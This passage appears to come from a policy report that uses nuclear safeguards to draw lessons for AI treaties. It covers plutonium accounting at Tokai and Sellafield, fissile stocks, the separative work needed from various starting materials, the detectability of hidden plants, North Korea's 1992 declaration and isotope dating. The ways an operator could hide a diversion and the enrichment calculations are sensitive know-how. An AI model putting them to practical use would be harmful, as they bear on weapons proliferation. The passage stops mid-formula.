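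### Missing plutonium at Tokai and Sellafield

Japan's plutonium fuel factory at Tokai started up in 1988. Operators soon noticed that plutonium powder was sticking to the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it, and collecting in cracks and corners. They worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory to build an instrument that measured the powder from outside, but its uncertainty was about 15%. By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg. Even if all of it was in the gloveboxes, the instrument could measure it only to within about 10 kg, so it could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity.

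The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open and recover the powder for chemical analysis. The operator refused until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, made the discrepancy public in 1994. The operator then shut the plant down, cleaned out the gloveboxes and installed new ones, at a cost of about $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg. The discrepancy had shrunk because staff recovered the material, although 10 kg is still more than one significant quantity.

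Fuel scrap at the same site was harder to measure. Press reports in the mid-1990s said it contained 100 to 150 kg of plutonium, much of it too impure for instruments to measure well. Lyman gives measurement errors of 10 to 50% for the most contaminated scrap, compared with the 4% that the IAEA expects. For 150 kg, an error of 10% makes the smallest detectable loss about 49 kg, or six significant quantities. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme in which the operator would blend the scrap into a uniform material that inspectors could analyse chemically. Lyman could find no public account of the outcome.

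In January 2003 Japan acknowledged that, since 1977, the site's reprocessing plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the estimated amount in the fuel it received. This was a different problem, called a shipper/receiver difference, which arises because reactor operators calculate the plutonium in used fuel and nobody measures it until the plant dissolves the fuel. A few months later Japan revised its explanation, attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to pieces of metal cladding from the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained.

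Lyman doubts that anyone could know such figures so exactly. The 118 kg assigned to waste and cladding is the doubtful part, since a 25% error, the IAEA's figure for stored waste, would be about 30 kg. The unexplained 59 kg is less than 1% of the plutonium the plant had processed, which totaled about 7 tonnes if, as Lyman says, 206 kg was nearly 3% of it. Either a small systematic error over 25 years or the slow removal of seven significant quantities could produce such a gap, and the balance alone could not show which had occurred.

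At Sellafield in Britain, an audit published in February 2005 showed a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kg. The operator, British Nuclear Fuels, said the figure did not mean any material had left its plants, and praised the accounting at its THORP reprocessing plant in particular. In May the public learned of a leak at THORP that had gone undetected for about nine months. A pipe feeding one of the two tanks where staff measured incoming plutonium had broken and released 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing about 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. The liquid had collected in a sealed cell inside the plant, and workers later pumped it back into tanks.

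This case is evidence both for and against accounting. The plant's safeguards staff gave the first warning when they found an unusual shipper/receiver difference in March 2005, while several of the safety instruments meant to detect a leak were not working. But by then about eight months had passed, against a detection goal of one month, and the 190 kg lost was nearly 24 significant quantities. At the illustrative plant, a single annual balance would have had about a 77% chance of detecting a loss of that size. In its review, the operator said its accounting system was meant to give overall balances, not to follow material from day to day, and recommended a new tracking system. Yet in 2001 staff of the company and of Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, had described frequent accounting at THORP as fully operational. Lyman found no sign that Euratom, which had its own access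 to the plant's data, noticed the leak any sooner.

### More frequent balances

Closing the balance more often, which safeguards staff call near-real-time accountancy, reduces the amount of material in each balance. The illustrative plant handles about 154 kg of plutonium a week, and 1% of that is about 1.5 kg. If that were the only contribution to σ, a weekly balance would have a 95% probability of detecting a sudden loss of about 5 kg, which is within the IAEA's goal. Miller made the same point in 1990.

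However, an inventory takes a week, so a plant cannot stop for one every week. Staff instead have to measure or estimate the plutonium while it is still in the tanks and pipes. If 500 kg is in process and the random error in measuring it is 0.5%, the opening and closing stocks together add an error of about 3.5 kg, which raises the detectable loss to about 13 kg. Testing weekly also produces more false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, a plant with no missing plutonium would have two or three a year. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in a year at about 5% requires a higher alarm threshold, which raises the detectable loss to about 18 kg.

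That is still far better than 263 kg, but it applies only to plutonium that disappears within a week. An operator could remove 8 kg over a year by taking about 150 grams a week, too little to show in any weekly result. Adding up the weekly results does not help, because each week's closing stock is the next week's opening stock, so the two cancel and the sum is just the annual balance, with its error of 80 kg.

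Statisticians have proved a more general form of this result. According to a summary by Sandia National Laboratories, Avenhaus and Jaech compared tests for a loss spread over several balances when inspectors do not know its pattern. The most sensitive test for a given period uses one balance for the whole period and ignores those in between. Drawing up balances more often or dividing the plant into smaller areas does not improve detection of such a loss, and can make it less likely. Burr and Hamada later found that the same limits apply when measurements have systematic errors. Smaller and more frequent balances do help inspectors find where and when material went missing, and they catch sudden losses sooner.

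### Inspectors' measurements, seals and cameras

The calculations so far assume that the operator's figures are honest. An operator who takes 30 kg from the illustrative plant could record the closing stock truthfully and hope that inspectors attribute the shortfall to measurement error, since 30 kg is well below the alarm threshold of 132 kg. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF. The operator could instead leave the records unchanged. MUF would then stay near zero, but some containers would hold less than their labels state.

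Inspectors look for short containers by measuring a random sample. The IAEA calculates the size of the sample from

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of containers, β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of containers that the operator would have to empty. If a store has 400 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, the operator has to empty four of them to get 8 kg. For a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four, inspectors must measure 176 containers. If the operator takes a tenth of the plutonium from each of 40 containers instead, a sample of 23 is enough to include one of them, but the instrument must then be good enough to notice that 10% is missing.

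Inspectors can also recalculate MUF with their own measurements in place of the operator's. If they measure most of the important stocks and flows, a diversion appears in the result even if the operator falsified the records. Inspectors' instruments have errors too, so this check helps mainly against falsified records. Inspectors also have to verify entries for waste and accidental losses, which an operator could exaggerate.

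Seals and cameras help inspectors keep track of material without estimating its amount. If the seal on a measured container is intact, inspectors need not measure the contents again. In effect, the seal turns bulk material into an item. If a store holds 5 tonnes of plutonium and each new measurement has an error of 0.5%, measuring it again introduces an error of 25 kg, while an intact seal introduces none. Cameras cover the doors and transfer routes through which someone would have to take the material. Shoman describes these measures as a way to maintain continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where material is and what has happened to it, alongside the accounts.

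How much the annual balance adds to seals and cameras depends on the size of the loss. Suppose, using an invented figure, that seals and cameras have a 90% chance of catching any removal from the illustrative plant, independently of the accounts. Adding the annual balance raises the chance of detection to just under 91% for a loss of 8 kg and to 99.5% for a loss of 263 kg. The balance therefore limits how much could have gone missing if the surveillance failed, but it is unlikely to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of material.

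The 90% is the weak point of this calculation. Inspectors can derive σ from thousands of past measurements, but they have no comparable record of attempts to get past a camera. Surveillance can also miss plutonium that leaves by an approved route, such as in a drum labelled as waste. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors have to remeasure the material, which reintroduces the measurement error.

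Rokkasho's safeguards system, which Lyman regarded in 2005 as the state of the art, combined these methods. Its designers named "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, Japan and the operator as the most important factor in its success, but Lyman objects that inspectors cannot expect this from a hostile government. He also criticises the IAEA for sharing a laboratory with the operator to save money, because this creates an opportunity for tampering. None of the reports he had seen claimed that the system could meet the detection goals. He suspected that the IAEA also doubted it could, but he based this on private communications, which are hard for anyone else to check.

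Frequent balances, inspectors' measurements and surveillance therefore make up for much of the measurement error at a large plant, but inspectors cannot express the result as a single tested probability. The problem is also concentrated in a few places, because most states under safeguards have no reprocessing plant or plutonium fuel factory, and much of their nuclear material is in fuel assemblies that inspectors can count.

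## Why is weapon-usable material scarce, and can its production be hidden?

Uranium is common, but it won't work in a weapon until someone enriches it from its natural 0.7% uranium-235. It makes up two or three parts per million of the Earth's crust, about as much as tin, and mines produce some 50,000 to 60,000 tonnes a year. Each significant quantity of highly enriched uranium (HEU) requires about 6 tonnes of natural uranium, so one year's mining could supply more than 8,000 significant quantities. Plutonium occurs in nature only as traces in uranium ore, so practically all the plutonium anyone holds came from a reactor.

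Plutonium is not scarce in used reactor fuel either. Used fuel from an ordinary power reactor contains about 1% plutonium, according to an appendix to the yearbook chapter by Kristensen and Korda (2026), *World nuclear forces*. Researchers from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of arms-control experts, wrote the appendix. About 800 kg of used fuel therefore contains a significant quantity. But the fuel is so radioactive that people can handle it only behind heavy shielding, and the plutonium can't be used in a weapon until a reprocessing plant has extracted it. So the scarce materials are HEU and separated plutonium.

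The line between weapon-usable uranium and other uranium is partly a convention. The IAEA draws it at 20% uranium-235, but the IPFM researchers cite studies showing that uranium above 10% could also make a practical weapon. Some designers of small reactors want fuel enriched to between 5% and 20%, and in September 2025 the enrichment company Urenco received a licence to enrich uranium up to 10% at its American plant. If such fuel came into wide use, more states would have a legitimate reason to hold uranium close to the line, and scarcity would help inspectors less.

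### Where full accounting begins

Under paragraph 34(c) of a comprehensive safeguards agreement, full accounting starts when uranium pure enough to enrich or make into fuel leaves the step that purified it. Ore and crude concentrate are therefore not covered. The state only has to tell the IAEA about imports of uranium concentrate and exports to states without nuclear weapons, and only if the concentrate is for nuclear use. Inspectors therefore don't have to measure huge amounts of dilute material, which a state could not use in a weapon without putting it through later stages.

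Paragraph 34(c) is open to interpretation. For decades the IAEA took the starting point to be the output of conversion plants, usually uranium hexafluoride. A 2003 IAEA policy paper moved it back to purified uranyl nitrate, a solution that forms earlier in conversion, according to a 2015 article from the Stimson Center, an American research institute. After that change, accounting at the Blind River refinery in Canada began when workers fed drums of concentrate into the production line, so tens of thousands of drums stored at the site remained outside it.

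A drum typically holds about 400 kg of concentrate, so 18 drums contain enough natural uranium for one significant quantity of HEU, and 10,000 drums contain enough for more than 500. Nobody suspects Canada of diverting any, but a state that wanted feed for a secret enrichment plant could take 18 drums a year from its own mill without the loss showing up in any material balance.

The Additional Protocol narrows this gap by requiring reports on mines, mills and holdings of impure uranium. But the state does not have to keep the detailed accounts that inspectors could use to check those reports. By 2015 the IAEA was considering another change, since some mills had begun to advertise concentrate pure enough for fuel fabrication. *Safeguards on uranium ore concentrate*, a conference paper from Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory, likewise considers whether purer concentrate should move some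 safeguards back to the mines and mills. The Stimson Center article predicted that several states would contest the change.

### World stocks and who holds them

At the start of 2025, the world had about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). These figures exclude material irradiated in a reactor. The table uses the yearbook appendix, which gives a slightly lower plutonium total because it counts some civilian stocks differently.

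| Owner | HEU (tonnes) | Separated plutonium (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 680 | 193 |
| United States | 476 | 88 |
| France | 29 | 105 |
| United Kingdom | 23 | 120 |
| China | 14 | 3 |
| India | 6 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 6 | 0.6 |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| North Korea | Uncertain, perhaps 0.3 to 1.9 | 0.04 |
| Iran | 0.3 | None listed |
| Japan | Included in other states | 44 |
| Other states | More than 4 | Small amounts |
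| World | 1,240 | 565 |

Russia and the United States own 93% of the world's HEU, and less than 1% of the world total is under international safeguards. Many of the stockpile figures are outside estimates. The estimate for Russia's military HEU is uncertain by 120 tonnes either way, which is more than 4,000 significant quantities. Scarcity therefore does little to help verify the stocks of the largest holders.

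States without nuclear weapons together own only about 4 tonnes of HEU and 47 tonnes of separated plutonium. Japan owns 44 tonnes of that plutonium but keeps about 36 tonnes of it in France and Britain. The Netherlands, Spain and Sweden also store their small stocks abroad. Most other states have no separated plutonium, and any HEU they have is usually research reactor fuel. Norway reported less than 4 kg of civilian HEU at the end of 2018, and Australia reported 2.7 kg in mid-2019.

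The totals change slowly. IPFM's *Global Fissile Material Report 2007* estimated 1,400 to 2,000 tonnes of HEU and about 500 tonnes of separated plutonium. The HEU total has fallen since then, largely because Russia kept diluting surplus weapon material into reactor fuel until 2013. The plutonium total has grown by less than 4 tonnes a year on average. To the nearest 5 tonnes, neither total changed in the year after Friess, Kütt and colleagues published their estimates in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*.

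Individual stocks can change much faster. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) records that France's plutonium grew by about 3 tonnes in that year, or 375 significant quantities, and Russia's civilian plutonium grew by 1.2 tonnes. Iran's HEU, enriched up to 60%, more than tripled in 15 months, from 124 kg in February 2024 to 275 kg a year later and 409 kg by May 2025. That increase was still far too small to show in the world total.

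Further reductions look unlikely for now. In 2025 the United States ended its programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium, and Russia formally left an agreement that required both countries to dispose of theirs. India, Pakistan and probably Israel are still producing material for weapons, and North Korea can.

### Why a small amount is informative

Most states should have no separated plutonium and little or no HEU, so even a trace of either in an unexpected place is useful evidence for inspectors. A trace of natural uranium would be much weaker evidence, because ordinary soil and dust contain uranium.

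Suppose, using invented numbers, that inspectors put the chance of a hidden enrichment programme at 5% and then find a particle of HEU. In a state that has declared no HEU, they might have a 50% chance of finding such a particle if the programme exists and a 1% chance if it does not, for example because a second-hand machine was contaminated. Finding one would raise the probability of a hidden programme to about 72%. In a state with a declared laboratory that works with HEU, those chances might be 95% and 90%, and finding a particle would leave the probability close to 5%.

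Even though weapon-usable material is scarce, a state may obtain it without producing it. The IPFM researchers note that Israel may have illicitly acquired about 300 kg of weapon-grade uranium, or about 11 significant quantities, from the United States in or before 1965. Monitoring production would not reveal such a transfer, so it would have to show up as missing material in the supplying state's accounts.

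### Two routes and few plants

A state that makes its own material has to either enrich uranium or irradiate it in a reactor and then reprocess it. The yearbook appendix lists 11 states with a working enrichment plant: Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, the Netherlands, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. IPFM's *Fissile material stocks* lists 14 because it also counts Argentina, Iran and Japan. But there is no evidence that Argentina's plant has produced anything since its announced reopening in 2015, Japan's has produced no enriched uranium since 2019, and the condition of Iran's plants is uncertain after the attacks of 2025 and 2026.

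Eight states have a working reprocessing plant: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Japan began building its large plant at Rokkasho in 1993 and now plans to start operating it in 2027. Britain closed its last reprocessing plant in 2022.

Israel is the only one of the eight that is not also on the enrichment list, so 12 states have a working plant of at least one kind. They are the nine nuclear-armed states plus Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands. The appendix lists 19 working enrichment plants and 12 working reprocessing plants. These few plants, like the few factories that make advanced AI chips, are chokepoints only if a state cannot secretly build another.

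### The work needed for one significant quantity

In the earlier example, making one significant quantity (27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%) from natural uranium took about 5,360 separative work units (SWU). That is less than a ten-thousandth of the combined annual capacity of the enrichment plants in the appendix, which is about 65 million SWU. Russia's largest plant, at Novouralsk, does that much work in about three and a half hours. North Korea's plant at Yongbyon, with an estimated capacity of 8,000 to 16,000 SWU a year, could produce one and a half to three significant quantities a year.

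Uranium that is already partly enriched needs much less work. The table gives results from the same equations for different starting materials, always with tails at 0.3%. The last column is for a small plant with a capacity of 5,360 SWU a year and ignores the time needed to start it up or rearrange its machines.

| Starting material | Uranium needed (kg) | Separative work left (SWU) | Time at the small plant |
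|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.711% | 6,070 | 5,360 | One year |
| Reactor fuel, 4% | 674 | 1,810 | Four months |
| Uranium at 20% | 127 | 510 | Five weeks |
| Uranium at 60% | 42 | 126 | Nine days |

Two thirds of the work of making weapon-grade uranium is done once the uranium is enriched to 4%, because most of the effort goes into separating uranium-235 from a very large amount of uranium-238. A hidden plant would therefore have less work to do if it started with declared reactor fuel, but diverting that fuel would leave a gap in the accounts. At 60%, little work remains. Iran's Fordow plant had a capacity of 11,000 to 18,000 SWU a year in February 2025, enough to perform the last step in the table in about three or four days.

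### Could a state hide another plant?

Gaseous diffusion, which uses porous barriers, was the main enrichment method of the early Cold War. Each stage raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43%, so reaching 90% uranium-235 takes thousands of stages. The K-25 plant, which the United States built in Tennessee during the Second World War, was half a mile long and covered about 18 hectares. At full capacity, the French diffusion plant at Tricastin used nearly all the electrical output of three large reactors.

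Centrifuges separate the gas far more efficiently. The following comparison uses typical values for electricity use.

| | Gaseous diffusion | Modern centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per SWU | 2,400 kWh | 50 kWh |
| Average power, large commercial plant (7.5 million SWU a year) | 2,050 MW | 43 MW |
| Average power, one significant quantity a year (5,360 SWU) | 1.5 MW | 31 kW |

Thirty-one kilowatts is about what 25 American homes use. The building can be small too. In 2010 North Korea told visiting scientists that its Yongbyon plant had 2,000 centrifuges and a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year, or 4 SWU per machine. At that rate, 1,340 machines could produce a significant quantity a year. If each took up a square metre with its pipes, they would fill less than a fifth of a football pitch. Iran's first-generation machines achieved a little under 1 SWU a year each, so a plant would need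 about 6,000 of them, which would still fit in an ordinary warehouse.

The following ratings come from IPFM's 2007 report and describe what outside observers could detect with the technology of the time.

| Activity | Satellite photographs | Heat seen by satellite | Air samples near the site | Air samples over a wide area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a reactor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reprocessing | No | No | Yes | Large plants only |
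| Converting uranium to hexafluoride | No | No | Yes | Large plants only, by modelling |
| Gaseous diffusion | Yes | Yes | Likely, by modelling | No |
| Centrifuge enrichment | No | No | Unlikely | No |

The chokepoint is thus strongest for plutonium, but even there the table overstates how easily production can be detected. Syria built a reactor at Al Kibar inside a plain building with no cooling tower. Inspectors had not found it before Israel bombed it in September 2007, and the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor. It had not yet started operating, so it gave off no heat for a satellite to detect. Diffusion plants can be hidden too. Argentina secretly built one at Pilcaniyeu and revealed it in 1983. Its capacity of about 20,000 SWU a year was tiny by commercial standards but enough for three or four significant quantities.

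Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is difficult to filter out because it barely reacts with anything. From 1995 to 2001, a Japanese institute measured the gas 60 km from the Tokai plant. IPFM's analysis found that the station would very probably have detected the separation of 8 kg of plutonium over 190 days or less. Conditions were favourable because no other reprocessing plant was working in the region. Around a small German plant that separated about 4 kg a week, weekly samples had a 70% chance of detecting the separation at 5 km, 40% at 39 km and 15% at 130 km, even with krypton drifting in from France and Britain.

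A network covering a whole country would be expensive, at about a million dollars per station plus running costs. The Additional Protocol allows wide-area sampling only with the approval of the IAEA's Board, which had not given it by 2007.

Centrifuge plants release very little uranium. The gas inside is below atmospheric pressure, so air tends to leak in rather than uranium out. Urenco's large plant at Gronau in Germany released the equivalent of only 2 grams of natural uranium a year, most of which had come in with the local air. Conversion plants are a better target for detection, because a modern one loses about 20 grams of uranium while preparing the 6 tonnes of feed for one weapon. IPFM suggested looking for particles that contain both uranium and fluorine, which would distinguish these releases from natural dust, but nobody had developed a detector to do this.

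Governments also try to control the equipment that a hidden plant would need. According to the IAEA's glossary, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, has one export list for reactors, reprocessing plants and equipment made specially for nuclear use, and another for goods that also have ordinary industrial uses. A suspicious order can expose a programme before it has a plant. These controls are much less effective once a state can make its own centrifuges, as Iran does. Since 2021, the IAEA has been unable to keep track of how many Iran makes.

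### How Natanz and Fordow came to light

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington about a secret nuclear site at Natanz. The source of the group's information remains disputed, and Western intelligence agencies may already have known of the site. When IAEA officials visited in February 2003, they found more than 100 centrifuges in a pilot plant and underground halls intended for more than 50,000. Under the rules then in force, Iran did not have to declare a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so building Natanz without telling the IAEA was not in itself a breach.

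Fordow is a smaller plant inside a mountain near Qom, designed for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced its existence and said their intelligence services had been watching it. Iran probably declared it because it had learned that they knew about the plant.

Material accounting found neither plant, and could hardly have done so, because neither had begun to enrich uranium and no declared material was missing. Satellite surveillance did not expose North Korea's centrifuge plant at Yongbyon to the public, although foreign analysts had watched the site for decades. North Korea revealed the plant to the visiting scientists in 2010, more than a year after IAEA inspectors had left the country. The country probably has at least one other, and IPFM's *Fissile material production* archive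 lists a June 2026 report on a new enrichment facility there.

This fits the wider account in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). National intelligence agencies, which have their own spies and satellites, voluntarily give tips to inspectors, who then investigate the suspected sites. Baker reports that safeguards under comprehensive agreements alone repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, while there is no known major failure where an Additional Protocol was also in force. That is encouraging, but the record would not include a plant that nobody has found, and states that agree to an Additional Protocol may be less likely to have something to hide.

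Safeguards were more useful once inspectors knew where to look. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories search these swipe samples for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. The share of uranium-235 in a particle shows how enriched the uranium is, while traces of plutonium and fission products can reveal reprocessing. In August 2003 inspectors took swipes at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, and the samples contained enriched uranium even though Iran had renovated the building. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas between 1999 and 2002. But most of the HEU particles found in Iran probably came from Pakistan on second-hand centrifuge parts, so finding a particle at a site does not prove that uranium was enriched there. Swipes also do not show how much material a plant produced, and they cannot reveal a plant that has not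 yet handled uranium or one that inspectors never enter.

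## What does the long life of fissile material let inspectors check years later?

Swipe samples can also show when a plant separated plutonium, even if inspectors take them years later, because traces of the plutonium remain and decay at known rates.

The half-life of a radioactive isotope is the time it takes for half of its atoms to decay. The table covers the isotopes that matter most here.

| Isotope | Half-life | Share lost in a year | Share left after 30 years |
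|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 704 million years | 0.0000001% | Practically all |
| Plutonium-239 | 24,100 years | 0.003% | 99.9% |
| Plutonium-240 | 6,560 years | 0.01% | 99.7% |
| Americium-241 | 432 years | 0.2% | 95% |
| Plutonium-241 | 14.3 years | 4.7% | 23% |
| Tritium | 12.3 years | 5.5% | 18% |

For a long-lived isotope, the share lost in a year is about 0.693 divided by the half-life in years. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,100 years, so a significant quantity, 8 kg, loses about 0.2 g a year. A 0.5% error in measuring the 8 kg would be 40 g, so decay barely affects a yearly material balance. The 25 kg of uranium-235 in a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium loses about 25 millionths of a gram a year.

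Decay matters more for plutonium from power reactors, because roughly a tenth of it is plutonium-241. A tonne of it loses nearly 5 kg in its first year, so Japan could attribute 29 kg of the gap at Tokai to decay. Accountants can correct for this loss if they know which isotopes the plutonium contains.

If someone hid 8 kg of plutonium-239 in 1990, only about 8 g of it has decayed since. The rest would still work in a weapon, so inspectors have reason to investigate old production, and the same long half-life preserves much of the evidence. Tritium decays much faster. A state with 100 g of it has to make 5.5 g a year to maintain its stock, and if it stops, only 18 g will be left after 30 years. A hidden stock of tritium therefore becomes less of a problem with time, as would a hidden stock of AI chips, though for other reasons.

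### Dating plutonium by its americium

Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241. Since americium is a different element, a reprocessing plant removes nearly all of it when it purifies the plutonium. Americium then builds up again, and the amount in a sample shows how long ago the purification took place. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, gives an equation for the age, which can be written as

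t = (1/λ) × ln(1 + A/P)

Here t is the time since separation in years, A is the amount of americium-241 in the sample and P is the amount of plutonium-241 left. λ is the decay rate of plutonium-241, about 0.0485 per year. The equation ignores the decay of americium-241, which is too slow to matter over a few years. A is about 5% of P one year after separation, 10% after two years and 16% after three.

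Albright used an older value for plutonium-241's half-life, 13.2 years, which would make a two-year-old sample look about two months younger. That difference would not matter to an inspector trying to tell 1989 from 1991.

The method depends only on a ratio, so a speck of plutonium is enough. According to Albright, the particle analysis that the IAEA adopted in the early 1990s could detect a few femtograms of plutonium (a femtogram is a millionth of a billionth of a gram). *Verification of the content, isotopic composition and age of plutonium* tested the dating method on eight small neutron sources containing plutonium, and the calculated ages agreed with the recorded production dates. *Decay Energy Spectrometry for Improved Nuclear Material Analysis at the IAEA NML* (2024) described a technique that measures plutonium isotopes and americium together, without first separating them chemically.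 In a sample with an activity of only 0.6 becquerels, the technique measured the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-239 to within about 10%.

A mixed sample gives a misleading date. If plutonium from 1989 and 1991 ends up in the same container, the ratio will give a date between the two.

### North Korea's declaration of 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and should have brought a safeguards agreement into force within 18 months, but did so only in April 1992. By then it had been running its small reactor at Yongbyon for about six years. It had also built most of a reprocessing plant nearby, which it called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

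In its first declaration to the IAEA, on 4 May 1992, the government said the laboratory had separated plutonium in a single campaign in the spring of 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods from the reactor. Accounts of the amount range from 84 to about 100 g, or roughly one eightieth of a significant quantity. In Albright's more detailed account, the rods had contained about 130 g, and operators recovered about 90 g and lost about 40 g to waste and equipment.

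Inspectors swiped the insides of the glove boxes where workers handled freshly purified plutonium, and took samples of the plutonium and the waste. The IAEA's laboratory in Austria and other laboratories in Europe and the United States found three inconsistencies.

The first inconsistency was in the dates. The americium in the glove box samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Operators had cleaned the glove boxes with solvents, which could in theory have removed one element more than the other and distorted the ratio. But samples from nearby areas where nobody had used solvents showed the same kind of inconsistency.

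The second was a mismatch between the plutonium and the waste. Plutonium-240 forms when plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron without splitting, so its share of the plutonium rises the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. Plutonium and waste from the same fuel should have the same plutonium-240 share. Göttsche, in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, gives 2.4% for the plutonium that North Korea presented and about 2.25% for the waste. Some of the waste must therefore have come from other fuel.

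Third, the IAEA calculated that the fuel had received more irradiation than North Korea claimed, and more irradiation means more plutonium in each tonne.

North Korea replied that its scientists had separated a few grams of plutonium in 1975 from the fuel of a Soviet-supplied research reactor, and that waste from that work had mixed with newer waste. It also said the IAEA had not allowed properly for uneven irradiation inside the reactor. It supplied few operating records to support either claim. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glove box measurements. Mixing in plutonium from 1975 could make a 1990 sample look older, but could not make it look as if it dated from 1991.

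### Why inspectors could not say how much

The measurements showed that the declaration was wrong, but the mismatch in plutonium-240 revealed little about how much plutonium was undeclared, because an isotope ratio is the same in a gram of plutonium as in a kilogram. The following example illustrates this. It assumes that the waste contains all 40 g that North Korea said it had lost, at 2.4% plutonium-240, and that operators lost 10% of an undeclared batch to the same waste. The shares in the first column are invented.

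| Plutonium-240 in the undeclared batch | Undeclared plutonium in the waste that would bring the mixture to 2.25% | Undeclared plutonium separated |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 8 g | 72 g |
| 2.2% | 120 g | 1.1 kg |
| 2.24% | 600 g | 5.4 kg |

All three cases give the same reading of 2.25%. The IAEA's inspectors considered two explanations that differed about as widely as these cases do. If North Korea had reprocessed more fuel from the research reactor than it admitted, it might have gained a few tens of grams of plutonium. If it had taken extra fuel from the Yongbyon reactor, it might have gained several kilograms.

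Göttsche writes that the IAEA concluded the undeclared plutonium amounted to kilograms. That is probably too strong. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, an excerpt from the agency's official history, leaves open whether it was grams or kilograms, as does Albright. (DPRK stands for the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, North Korea's official name.)

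The well-known estimate of 6 to 13 kg of plutonium combined the samples with intelligence. Albright used the plutonium-240 in the samples to calculate that each tonne of fuel had contained 0.27 to 0.30 kg of plutonium. Nobody outside North Korea had seen any fuel leave the reactor, so the number of tonnes removed had to be estimated. American officials said the reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, which was long enough to replace at least half of the 50-tonne core, judging by similar British reactors. Removing 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel would have yielded 7 to 14 kg of plutonium. Recovering 90% of that would give the estimated 6 to 13 kg. Albright treated this as a credible upper bound, enough for one or perhaps two weapons, and the declared 100 g as the lower bound.

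Examining more waste could have narrowed the range, because the quantity of waste depends on how much fuel a plant has processed. American satellite photographs showed two structures at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores and were missing from the declaration. Workers had covered one with earth and landscaped it. The other was a two-storey building, and they had piled earth around its lower floor so that it looked like one storey. Earlier photographs showed trenches running to it from the Radiochemical Laboratory. Inspectors had visited this building in September 1992, before they received the photographs, and had seen no sign of a basement.

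North Korea refused to let inspectors examine either place, saying both were military sites. In February 1993 the IAEA's Board endorsed a demand for a special inspection, which can include places a state has not declared. North Korea responded in March by announcing that it would leave the NPT, but it suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

### The unloading of the reactor core

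Inspectors could also settle the question by examining the fuel still in the reactor. North Korea said almost all of it was the original load from 1986. If operators had secretly replaced much of the fuel in 1989, the replacement rods would have been in the reactor for only five years.

The core held about 7,700 rods in 812 channels. The IAEA wanted a few hundred rods from specific positions, because fuel near the centre receives several times as much irradiation as fuel near the edge. Without knowing a rod's position, inspectors could not tell whether a lightly irradiated rod had spent eight years at the edge or a much shorter time nearer the centre.

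On 12 May 1994 North Korea told the IAEA that it had already begun unloading fuel from its reactor. It let inspectors watch the rest of the unloading but would not let them select rods, and offered samples from the storage pond instead. The agency refused because nobody could tell which part of the core the rods in the pond had come from, and "without such identification, future measurements would be meaningless". North Korea had said that unloading would take two months, but operators used a second machine and worked around the clock. They had removed almost half the fuel by 27 May and most of it by mid-June. On 2 June the IAEA declared that it could no longer select the rods it needed.

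The unloading left the isotopes in each rod unchanged, but inspectors could no longer match each rod to its original position. The fuel contained an estimated 17 to 33 kg of plutonium, and North Korea reprocessed it in 2003.

An October 1994 agreement between North Korea and the United States froze the plants at Yongbyon but put off inspection of the suspected waste stores for years. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) records 17 rounds of technical talks that made no progress on the key issues. In 2000 the agency estimated that verifying North Korea's first declaration would take three to four years, but North Korea would not discuss the work. In December 2002 North Korea ordered the inspectors out, and the agency never verified the declaration.

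### Reading a reactor's graphite

Fuel passes through a reactor, but much of the structure around it stays in place for the reactor's whole life. Nuclear archaeology uses structures like these to reconstruct past production. The best-developed method analyses graphite, the form of carbon that many plutonium-producing reactors use to slow neutrons.

Even purified graphite contains traces of other elements, such as boron and titanium. Neutrons gradually change the proportions of their isotopes. Boron-10, for example, absorbs neutrons readily, while boron-11 hardly does. In simplified form, the ratio of the first to the second falls as

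R = R₀ × e^(−σΦ)

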